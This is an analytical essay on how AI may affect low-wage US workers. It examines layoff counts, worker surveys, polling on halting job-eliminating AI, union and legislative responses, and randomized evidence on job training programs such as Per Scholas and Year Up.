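Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, or 28% of the total, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures. From January to November, they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier.

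Those increases are large, but the number of cuts blamed on AI is still small. US employers lay off or fire roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, or nearly 19 million over 11 months, and the cuts blamed on AI are less than 1% of that total. The monthly number of cuts blamed on AI also varies widely. November's was more than 16 times October's, which suggests that a few big announcements make up much of it.

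The cuts also don't seem to be concentrated in low-paid industries, although Challenger doesn't report pay. Technology companies accounted for 26% of all announced cuts in 2026. Cuts in retail and in warehousing were both down 77% from the year before, but cuts in transportation nearly tripled, to 45,685. In November, the companies that blamed AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms, Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

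Employers probably blame AI for job cuts too often. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, will sound better to investors if she talks about AI. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet do their work. Announced cuts are also only plans, and four-year plans often change. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

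Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) describes a test from Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast: a company's plan should name the work that AI changes. If an insurer says that it needs fewer claims clerks because software now reads routine claims, an outsider can check whether that is plausible, which isn't possible if the insurer says only that it is becoming an "AI-first" company.

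But the count misses many job losses, especially in low-paid work. Small employers rarely announce layoffs, and a company that fears bad publicity can call a cut "restructuring". A bank that ends its contract with an outside call center has no layoffs of its own to announce, even if the call center's workers lose their jobs.

High turnover hides even more job losses. Suppose a call center has 100 agents and 40 of them quit every year. If the company starts using a bot and hires only 20 replacements, it has cut a fifth of its staff in a year with no layoffs to announce. Low-paid jobs tend to have high turnover, so AI could reduce their number this way for years before it had much effect on Challenger's figures.

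### What workers say has happened to them

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of workers, conducted from July 30 to August 4, 2026. About 3% of 1,250 employed US adults said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023 (Dixon, 2026, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*). About 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had received a promotion they thought was related to AI.

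YouGov surveyed only people who had a job at the time, a limitation Dixon acknowledges. The survey therefore left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, the group AI has hurt most.

Counting the unemployed could, at most, roughly double the share of people who have lost a job to AI. Unemployment was 4.1% that summer, so of every 100 people in the labor force, about 96 had jobs and 4 were looking for one. Of the 96, about 3 had lost a job to AI and found another. If a quarter of the unemployed had also lost a job to AI, the total would rise from about 3% to 4%. If all of them had, it would be 7%, still far less than HarrisX's 49% might suggest. This calculation leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and with the labor force shrinking, there may be a fair number of them.

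The 3% could also be too high. It represents about 38 people in an opt-in panel, so a small number of careless answers can make up much of the total. Workers also may not know why they lost a job. A copywriter who lost a client might blame ChatGPT when the client had run out of money.

The survey's total is more than 20 times Challenger's. Around 160 million people in the US have jobs, and 3% of them is nearly 5 million. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, when Challenger began to track them. Both totals are probably wrong, and the true number may lie between them. Some people in the survey misjudge or misreport what happened to them, and Challenger counts only announced cuts.

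Dixon's published results combine workers at all pay levels, so they can't show whether low-wage workers have lost more jobs to AI than others have. They also can't show that HarrisX's respondents were wrong, because HarrisX asked them about the future. The 3% figure covers three and a half years, mostly with weaker AI than exists now, so it is a poor guide to the next ten years.

### Who could cope with losing a job

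Two people whose jobs are equally exposed to AI can face very different consequences if they lose those jobs. Economists use the term "adaptive capacity" for how well a worker could cope with job loss, given their savings, age, transferable skills and local job openings. Manning and Aguirre estimated it for 356 occupations that cover about 96% of US workers.

They used four measures for each occupation:

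- the typical worker's savings, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses, and after subtracting unsecured debt such as credit card balances
- how similar the job's skills are to those of other jobs, with more weight on jobs that are growing
- how many jobs there are per square mile where these workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score

They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. Secretaries scored 14, so the average secretary is better placed to cope than only 14% of US workers.

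In general, the most exposed workers are also the best placed to cope. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. This is largely because highly exposed jobs tend to pay well, which leaves workers with more savings.

But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the total, were in the most exposed quarter and also in the quarter least able to cope. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, found that 86% of them were women. Most of them do office work:

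| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Payroll clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
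| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

General office clerks and the two groups of secretaries make up about 5 million of the 6.1 million. Receptionists are not in the total because their score of 30 is just above the cutoff of 25. Moving the cutoff to 30 would add them and three smaller occupations, raising the total to about 7.4 million. So 6.1 million is a rough estimate of the group's size.

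These workers are spread fairly evenly around the country. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The lowest are in places like San Jose and Seattle.

The scores are averages, so they hide large differences within an occupation. A 58-year-old secretary with a paid-off house and a working husband is in a much better position than a 30-year-old single mother with the same job and credit card debt, but the index would count the older woman's age against her occupation and leave out her house. Manning and Aguirre also gave the four measures equal weight to keep the index simple and transparent, though they acknowledge that some may matter more than others.

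### A smaller chance of a bigger loss

Many low-wage workers outside offices are less likely to lose their job to AI soon, but losing it would hurt them more. In an invented example, a financial analyst has a 10% chance of losing her job to AI in the next five years, and a cashier has a 5% chance. Either would be out of work for 26 weeks after losing the job.

| | Cashier | Financial analyst |
|---|---|---|
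| Weekly pay | $600 | $1,900 |
| Weekly unemployment benefit | $300 | $500 |
| Weekly spending | $580 | $1,500 |
| Savings | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Income lost in 26 weeks | $7,800 | $36,400 |
| How long the savings last | Under 4 weeks | 30 weeks |

The analyst loses far more money, but she can pay her bills until she finds another job. The cashier runs out of savings in the fourth week and then has to borrow, fall behind on rent or take the first job available. Spells of 26 weeks are not rare, as Irwin and Brown reported that more than a quarter of unemployed Americans in October 2026 had been out of work for at least six months.

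Some evidence contradicts the idea that low-paid workers lose more. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, workers with a bachelor's degree earned 20% less after losing a job, while high school dropouts earned only 3% less. A cashier can often find another job that pays about the same, because she has little seniority or specialized skill to lose. But a Swedish study found that better-educated workers lost less. And even a cashier whose next job pays the same has to cover her rent while she looks for it.

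Office clerks are about as exposed to AI as financial analysts, and many have savings closer to a cashier's. I think they and call center agents have the best reason of any low-wage workers to answer "likely" to HarrisX's question.

AI may also affect cashiers and aides without taking their jobs. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks who move into child care, where few tasks are exposed to AI. If enough of them did, child care workers would face more competition for jobs and lower pay.

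## What it means that 70 percent would stop job-eliminating AI

HarrisX asked workers whether, if they had the power, they would "stop AI companies from developing AI technology that could eliminate a lot of jobs". According to Merit America's *Nationwide Survey of Low Wage Workers* (2025), 70% said yes. The share was 77% in Boston, though chance could explain the difference.

The question mentions that AI would eliminate a lot of jobs, but it doesn't mention any benefit that people would give up by stopping it. Respondents can say yes without thinking about higher prices or delayed medical discoveries. Because the power to stop the companies is hypothetical, respondents also don't have to consider how anyone would do it, or whether foreign companies would carry on. HarrisX offered no option between yes and no, so people who wanted to slow AI down, tax it or make employers compensate the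 workers they replace had to choose between stopping the companies and letting them go ahead.

Only 31% of workers gave the stronger yes, while 39% gave the milder one. Another 25% gave a milder no, and 5% gave a strong no. Workers who felt strongly favored stopping job-eliminating AI by about six to one, but most workers didn't feel strongly. If just over half of the workers who gave the milder yes had said no instead, the result would have been an even split.

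People can also hold a firm view on an issue that matters little to them. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a January survey, although it had gained more importance than any other issue over the past year.

### Liking AI and wanting to stop it

In the HarrisX survey, 48% of workers felt positive about AI, and 70% would stop AI that eliminates jobs. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of workers must have held both views. That is more than a third of those who felt positive.

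These views are compatible because the two questions cover different things. A home health aide may like the app that writes up her visit notes and still want to stop software that would put her sister's whole call center out of work. CBS News (2026) found a similar mix of views in a May poll of US adults. In that poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace workers and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have believed both.

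HarrisX reported in its memo that the wish to stop job-eliminating AI extended to workers who thought their own role was unlikely to be affected. It gave no percentage for them, but the published results imply a minimum. Even if all of the 49% who expected to lose their job were among the 70% who would stop the technology, the remaining 21% of the sample must have come from the 51% who thought job loss unlikely. That is at least two in five of that group.

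The 70% figure is a poor measure of how many workers fear for their own jobs. Some who feel safe may want to stop job-eliminating AI out of concern for their children or neighbors. Others may expect to keep their job but face more competition for it.

### What other polls found

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll of a randomly recruited panel of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026). In a YouGov poll that May, 71% had said it was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026).

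Polls differ partly because only some let people say they don't know. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view in February and 16% were not sure, while YouGov's published answers did not include a "not sure" option. If 16% of each side in the HarrisX survey had chosen "not sure", the share who would stop job-eliminating AI would have been 59% instead of 70%.

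People who think AI is moving too fast may want to slow it down rather than stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a September poll, said in its headline that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. Someone could support that pause without objecting to safe AI that replaces cashiers.

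AI regulation also has broad support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, 77% of voters called regulation extremely or very urgent, and voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation (Balara, 2026).

Some pollsters made people choose between limits on AI and something else they might want. In another Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), the choice was between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) set strict regulation against minimal regulation to promote innovation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested a ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved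 it safe, against two alternatives.

| Poll | The choice | Chose the tighter limit | Chose the looser one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarrisX, Oct.–Nov. 2025 | Stop development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs, or don't | 70% | 30% |
| Balara, Dec. 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Blue Rose Research, Mar. 2026 | Help for displaced workers even if it limits tech profits, or incentives to innovate even if jobs go | 58% | 20% |
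| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Rutgers, Aug. 2026 | Strict regulation, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

Support for the ban dropped from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards. HarrisX's question resembles the choice between a ban and no regulation, because a worker who said no was letting the companies go ahead with no assurance of any rules. Many of the 70% might have preferred rules to stopping the companies if HarrisX had offered them.

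The drop in that poll may be larger than it would be in a question about jobs. The poll wasn't about job loss, and its standards option promised to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, which is hard to turn down. It also sampled likely voters from opt-in panels. But the AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with local data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Support for a ban fell from 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules to 38% for an identically worded ban when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections such as retraining.

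None of these results shows whether low-wage workers are more likely than other people to want to stop AI. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Yet in Balara's 2025 poll, voters earning under $50,000 were less likely than others to expect AI to widen the income gap (37% against 49%). The closest evidence on policy is a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters, described in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, in which 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and spending the money on the unemployed. That is almost the same as HarrisX's 70%, but the tax would let the technology go ahead.

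### What happens when the question names a cost

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested how people's views change when they learn what they would give up by refusing AI. In their study, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults rated a selection of occupations twice. They first considered AI as it was, then imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

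In other words, the share of occupations without public support for automation fell from 70% to 42%. Because these are shares of occupations rather than people, they can't be subtracted from HarrisX's result. People who rate the same job twice may also think the researchers expect a different answer the second time. Still, a 28-point change is large, and HarrisX's question gave workers no such information.

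Most low-wage workers also don't do the jobs people would protect. Participants rejected AI in child care, therapy and the clergy, however good or cheap it became. They objected much less to replacing clerks and data entry keyers, and they were ready to accept AI cashiers before AI could do the job. Customers who agree with a cashier that job-eliminating AI should be stopped may therefore still accept AI replacing cashiers.

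Foreign competition seems to matter less to people. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. But most people don't notice day to day which country leads in AI, whereas they would notice higher prices. Blue Rose Research named a tradeoff that is even easier to accept, lower profits for tech companies.

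### What governments and unions have done

HarrisX asked only about development, but most real proposals limit how employers use AI or make it more expensive. The difference matters to workers because even if every AI company stopped its research tomorrow, a clinic could still replace its receptionist with a phone-booking system already on sale.

| Measure | Status | Effect on AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
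| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract | In force until September 2030 | Stops use of fully automated equipment |
| Las Vegas Culinary Union contracts | Agreed in 2023 for five years | Slow use, through advance notice and severance pay |
| Long Beach, California, self-checkout rule | Took effect in September 2025 | Slows use, by requiring a worker for every three machines |
| California bills requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks | Governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024 | Would have stopped driverless use |
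| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 | Would slow use, by letting callers ask for a person |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 | Would do neither directly; employers would report layoffs caused by AI |
| Moratorium on building data centers | Introduced in Congress in 2026 | Would slow both development and use |
| Tax on the use of AI | Proposed in 2026 | Would slow use, by raising its cost |
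| Calls to pause the most powerful AI | No legal force | Would stop some development |

The dockworkers' contract is the clearest case of workers stopping automation. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association ratified it in February 2025, a few months after a three-day strike. It bars equipment that works without human involvement, but ports can still bring in machines that need an operator. The contract has no effect on the development of automated equipment, and manufacturers continue to improve automated cranes for ports such as Rotterdam.

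Few low-wage workers could win a contract like that. Dockworkers can close ports from Maine to Texas, but only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. The Culinary Union's members, who include hotel housekeepers and cooks, have more in common with HarrisX's respondents than dockworkers do. Their contracts let employers bring in new technology but require them to warn the union and pay workers who lose their jobs to it.

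Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the data center bill. Common Dreams reports that it would halt construction nationwide until safeguards for workers, consumers and communities were in place. This bill comes closest to what HarrisX asked about, because developers need computing power to train new models. But existing data centers would keep running, and companies could build new ones abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar proposed the tax, which would pay for jobs programs. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

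The best-known calls for a pause are more about losing control of AI than about losing jobs. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In 2025, it called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

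### Arguments for and against stopping

The first argument for stopping job-eliminating AI is that the people it harms are not the people who gain. A clerk who loses her job to software is badly hurt by a change she didn't choose, while the gains go to shareholders, customers and workers whose skills AI makes more valuable. Stopping the technology would prevent her loss, so she wouldn't have to rely on anyone to compensate her.

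Economists usually reply that compensating the workers who lose from AI would leave everyone better off than banning it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents this argument using a model with two groups, workers AI can replace and workers it helps. Suppose there are 100 replaceable workers earning $40,000 each and 50 others earning $80,000 each. AI cuts the first group's pay to $34,000 and raises the second group's to $100,000, so total pay rises from $8 million to $8.4 million. Restoring the first group's pay would cost $600,000, which a 12% tax on the second group would cover, leaving them with $88,000 each.

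The tax has to be higher when there are more workers to compensate. With 150 replaceable workers it would be 18%, and the second group would keep only $2,000 of their $20,000 raise. The model also shows only that a government *could* compensate everyone. In YouGov's poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everybody. But a government with enough support to stop AI companies would presumably also have enough support to tax them.

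Another argument for restraint is that companies may automate more than is good even for themselves. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out that workers are also customers. In a hypothetical town with 20 identical companies, replacing a worker saves one company $10,000, but the worker then spends less, which costs the 20 companies a total of $15,000 in profit. The company that replaced her bears only $750 of that loss, so it gains $9,250 while the 20 companies together lose $5,000. If every company does the same, each ends up $5,000 worse off.

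Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation would fix this by charging each company for the harm it does to the others, while retraining or a universal basic income would not. That supports making automation more expensive rather than banning it. Their argument also depends on AI displacing workers faster than the economy can find them new jobs, but Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of generative AI on layoffs or job postings so far. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon.

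Money may not replace everything people lose when AI takes their jobs. In an experiment described in *Creative destruction* (2026), games made entirely by AI outperformed those made by amateurs and professionals, even when customers knew which games AI had made. The human designers had enjoyed the work and taken pride in it, and official economic measures would not record the loss of that satisfaction. They had also expected their own games to sell better, so they had no reason to prepare for being replaced. But designing games is more fun than many low-paid jobs, and a mail sorter might happily give up the sorting if she could keep the pay.

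Low-wage workers could also gain from cheaper goods and services. If AI lowered prices by 1%, a household that spends $30,000 a year would save $300. A cashier who is out of work for 26 weeks could lose $7,800, as much as 26 such households save in a year. So if more than one household in 26 lost a job this way, the group would be worse off that year. It could gain overall in later years, since prices would stay lower and most of those who lost jobs would find other work. These gains depend on companies passing on their savings, which they are less likely to do where they have few competitors.

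Opponents of stopping also argue that other countries would continue without the US. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 36% of Americans think China leads in AI, while 12% think the US does. If US companies stopped developing this AI, US employers might buy foreign software, and workers would lose their jobs anyway. This is a good objection to a ban on development alone. It is weaker against limits on use, at least for local jobs, because a Chinese company can't replace a cashier in Ohio unless an Ohio store buys its machines. Call centers are more exposed, because if the US barred them from using AI, they could lose their contracts to centers abroad that use it.

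The hardest practical problem with stopping job-eliminating AI is identifying it before it exists. A chatbot that helps a receptionist draft letters can also answer her calls if given extra software. Researchers can't reliably say which jobs are at risk even from current models, so a developer would struggle to predict how many a new model would eliminate. A ban on any AI that could eliminate many jobs might cover nearly every advanced model, including those that scientists want for medical research.

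Governments and unions can avoid some of this difficulty by waiting until an employer uses the technology. An inspector can see whether a truck has a driver or a crane has an operator. But in an office there is often nothing to see, because an employer can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

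## Job training, the remedy most respondents chose

When HarrisX asked workers to choose between two government responses to job losses from AI, 67% chose new job training programs and 33% chose new social support programs. Most workers chose training in every place HarrisX reported on, from 65% in New York City to 75% in Colorado.

The wording gave training an advantage. In Merit America's slides, the training option was for the government to "prepare the workforce and prevent significant unemployment from AI", while the other option was support for people already unemployed because of AI. Workers therefore had to choose between preventing layoffs and helping people afterward, so a cashier who would want generous benefits if she lost her job could still pick training.

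HarrisX also introduced the question by saying that AI might eliminate many jobs while creating new, different ones. This introduction makes training look more useful by suggesting that there will be jobs to train for.

### Do workers reject income support?

Many workers wanted the government to pay for training, although the HarrisX press release contrasted demand for training with guaranteed income and government programs. When HarrisX asked who should pay for training and let people pick several answers, 46% picked the federal government, 42% state or local government, 41% large employers and 30% individuals.

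In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that they would still look for meaningful work if they had a guaranteed income, including 34% who agreed strongly. These respondents might also welcome the money. A home health aide, for example, might take the income, drop her night shifts and keep the clients she likes.

Fifty-seven percent of respondents felt positive about a society that would meet everyone's basic needs but where hard work would get nobody ahead. More felt very positive (20%) than very negative (14%).

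*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. In the 2024 version of the results, the larger payment lowered employment by about two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Most people kept working, as HarrisX's respondents said they would. But few people can live comfortably on $1,000 a month, so the experiment tested a much weaker incentive to quit than the survey did.

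Other pollsters have let people support several policies at once, and they find much less of a gap between training and income support.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters in July 2026 about using a tax on AI companies to fund various programs. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 people choose every policy they would ask for from a list that included a "dividend", which would share taxes on AI companies among all Americans.

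| Poll | How people answered | Training | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarrisX, Oct.–Nov. 2025 | Chose one of two | 67% | 33% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | Supported or opposed each, with an AI tax paying for it | 74% | 70% expanded unemployment insurance; 59% basic income |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Ticked all they wanted | 37% | 40% AI dividend; 36% easier unemployment benefits |

Training led by 34 points in the HarrisX survey, where respondents had to choose. It led unemployment insurance by only 4 points when voters judged each policy separately, and Verasight's three results are a statistical tie. The other polls covered voters or adults in general, so low-wage workers could differ. Still, they suggest that many of the 67% who chose training in the HarrisX survey would also have accepted income support.

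Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay, is popular too. According to The Next Big Think's *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026), at least 57% of workers supported each policy the poll tested, including wage insurance. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), who work for the organizations behind the poll, reported in *Milken-Harris Poll* that 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing workforce transition programs now. They wrote that workers wanted help, "not a check to sit it out". Wage insurance does give workers money, but only if they take a new job. The policies listed in *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* don't include a basic income, so the results don't show that workers would refuse one.

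There is better evidence that Americans prefer paid work to income without it. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reported that they favored a jobs guarantee over a universal basic income as a response to job loss. That supports part of the press release's claim, but a jobs guarantee would be a very large government program.

### Would 86 percent really enroll?

The 86% who said they would take free training combines 47% who gave the stronger answer and 39% who gave the milder one. Saying yes to a free course with no start date requires little commitment. Only 32% had ever taken part in a job training or certificate program, another 34% had considered one, and 33% had done neither. So at least 19% of the sample said they would take free training but had never considered a program (86 + 33 − 100).

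In a survey by the jobs and education nonprofit JFF (2026), 62% of those who wanted to use AI tools more planned to experiment on their own, and 25% planned to take a free course from a local organization. These figures are only a rough guide, since the question was only about AI and some people may not have known of a free course nearby, but they suggest that actual enrollment would fall well short of 86%.

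HarrisX also asked whether access to ongoing training would make workers more or less confident about working in an AI economy. It reported that 76% would feel more confident, and wrote in its press release that training would "dramatically boost" their confidence, but only 25% chose the stronger answer. The other 24% said they would feel less confident. That is an odd response to an offer of training, but HarrisX published no "no difference" answer, so many of them may have expected training not to matter.

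Cost was the most common obstacle to training. Asked about the biggest thing holding them back, 50% of workers named the cost of programs, 31% life circumstances, 28% convenience or flexibility and 22% not knowing which program to choose. All answers to the question add up to 206%, so people evidently chose about two each. Cost was therefore one of the main obstacles for half of them, but not necessarily the biggest.

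HarrisX also asked workers whether other expenses had ever led them to decide against training or education. Housing was the most common answer (60%), followed by groceries (57%) and personal debt (52%). The press release attributed the 60% to housing costs "alone", but workers named four or five costs on average.

Some of these answers look too high. For example, 30% of respondents said childcare costs had stopped them from taking a course, but only 34% were parents. Either nearly nine in ten parents had given up a course over childcare, or people without children at home also chose that answer. Some of them may have been remembering when their children were small, and others may have ticked every expense they found hard to pay.

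### The sponsor's interest

Merit America charges $5,700 for a program, though some learners pay nothing. It also has a growing interest in public funding. In its 2025 impact report, it announced an online college for working adults, which donors will fund until the college gains accreditation and qualifies for federal financial aid.

The sponsor could gain if the government spent more on training, as the survey's training option proposed. But voters also backed training in the Data for Progress poll, so the sponsor's stake doesn't mean that workers' interest in it was made up.

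Merit America published some results that don't suit it very well. On-the-job training was the most popular type, and an online course can't provide it. Only 19% picked mentorship or coaching, a large part of what Merit America offers. And 60% were interested in a skilled trade or technical job (HarrisX's examples included electrician and mechanic), but most of Merit America's courses lead to office and computer work.

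### Training that has raised pay

The best evidence that training works comes from sectoral training, the researchers' term for programs aimed at a particular industry. An information technology program, for example, finds out which skills local employers want, teaches them and helps its graduates get hired.

To test a program, researchers offer places to a random selection of suitable applicants. The rest can look for training elsewhere. Since chance alone decides who gets an offer, a later difference in the two groups' average earnings measures the effect of the offer. The researchers count everyone who received an offer, including those who dropped out, so a program can't improve its results by leaving out its failures.

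Two such trials have tested Per Scholas, a nonprofit in the Bronx. *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, describes both. Arnold Ventures paid for the long-term follow-up of the second. It also summarizes a trial of Year Up, a full-time program for young adults, and updated that summary in 2026. Its *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* covers Project QUEST, a San Antonio program that helps low-income adults study full-time.

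| Program | People in the trial | Gain in average yearly earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, first trial | 443 adults | $4,663 (32%) in year 2 | Not reported |
| Per Scholas, second trial | 700 adults | $5,466 (15%) in year 8; $1,971 (5%) in year 10 | About $8,000 |
| Year Up | 2,544 adults aged 18 to 24 | $8,251 (30%) in year 7 | About $28,300 |
| Project QUEST | Low-income adults | $5,726 (20%) in year 9; $4,616 (15%) in year 11 | Not reported |

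These are large effects for social programs. In the second Per Scholas trial, people offered the 15-week training course earned about $304,500 over ten years, and the comparison group earned $262,500. The difference of $42,000 is about $81 a week over the decade. The gain shrank in the last two years to an amount that could be due to chance, so it may have been wearing off.

But being offered Per Scholas training did little to keep people in work. In the third year, 81% of the people offered it had jobs, compared with 75% of the others. From the fifth year on, there was almost no difference. The gains came from better-paid jobs, whereas HarrisX had described training to respondents as a way to prevent unemployment.

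The training also didn't lift most people out of the group that HarrisX surveyed. In the tenth year, those offered a place earned an average of $44,765, still under $50,000, although the average includes people who weren't working.

Other providers have had less success with the same approach. The second Per Scholas trial was part of WorkAdvance, a larger trial of four providers. St. Nicks Alliance, a Brooklyn nonprofit, offered training in environmental cleanup and related work, which did not raise earnings. The other two providers, in Oklahoma and Ohio, were new to this kind of training and had promising but uneven results. *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*, by MDRC, the nonprofit research group that ran the trial, concludes that sectoral programs can raise earnings but that not all of them will.

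Trials like these also can't show what would happen if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Suppose a city has ten openings for help desk technicians and 30 applicants. Training may help one applicant get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The trial correctly records her gain, but 20 applicants are still left without a job. Training reduces unemployment only if it fills jobs that would have stayed empty or leads employers to create new ones.

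### Federal retraining and workers exposed to AI

The main federal job training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, pays for a much wider range of courses, from truck driving to bookkeeping, but the evidence for this kind of training is weaker. In 2017, the research firm Mathematica published a randomized evaluation of the programs under an earlier law. It found that access to training funding had not raised people's earnings after 30 months. However, many people in the comparison group had found training elsewhere, and 30 months is a short time for people who spend part of it in class.

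A more recent study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), looks at workers whose old jobs were exposed to AI. It uses records of 1.9 million spells of training between 2012 and 2024 to compare people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024.

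Many of these trainees had the same jobs as HarrisX's respondents. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that common occupations in the highly exposed group included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

The $3,000 figure is probably too high. It comes to $12,000 a year, more than twice the largest yearly gain in the second Per Scholas trial, and ordinary federal courses are unlikely to do that much better than one of the country's most successful programs. The researchers matched people on their records instead of assigning them to training at random. A laid-off clerk who signs up for a six-month course may be more determined than one who doesn't, or have a partner who can pay the rent, and her records won't show either.

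An earlier summary of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), attributed the gains to the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. The researchers suggested that a training certificate helps more when companies have to consider people they would normally pass over. In November 2026 employers were cutting jobs, so people finishing courses now may gain less.

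The research is more useful for choosing what to train for. In the earlier version, exposed workers who aimed for jobs that make heavy use of AI gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. In the revised version, Hyman and colleagues attributed most of the gains to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses in working with AI. On this evidence, displaced office clerks would do better on average to leave exposed work than to specialize in it. However, the researchers also estimated that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations could earn more by moving toward AI.

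### What is known about Merit America's results

Merit America (2023) announced that its alumni's average salary had risen from $26,000 to $50,000 three or more months after they finished, based on an analysis by two University of Virginia professors it had engaged. Merit America (2025) later reported its own estimate for 2024, a rise from $27,800 to $48,500.

These figures compare the same people before and after the program, with no comparison group. That can be misleading, as the first Per Scholas trial shows. Participants had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before the trial began.

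| | Earnings in year 2 | Rise from $10,833 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered Per Scholas training | $19,343 | $8,510 |
| Not offered it | $14,680 | $3,847 |
| Effect of the offer | $4,663 | |

Of the $8,510 rise, 45% would probably have happened without Per Scholas, because people often apply for training when they are out of work or at a low point, and many then recover without it. If the researchers had followed only the people offered training, they would have credited Per Scholas with the whole rise.

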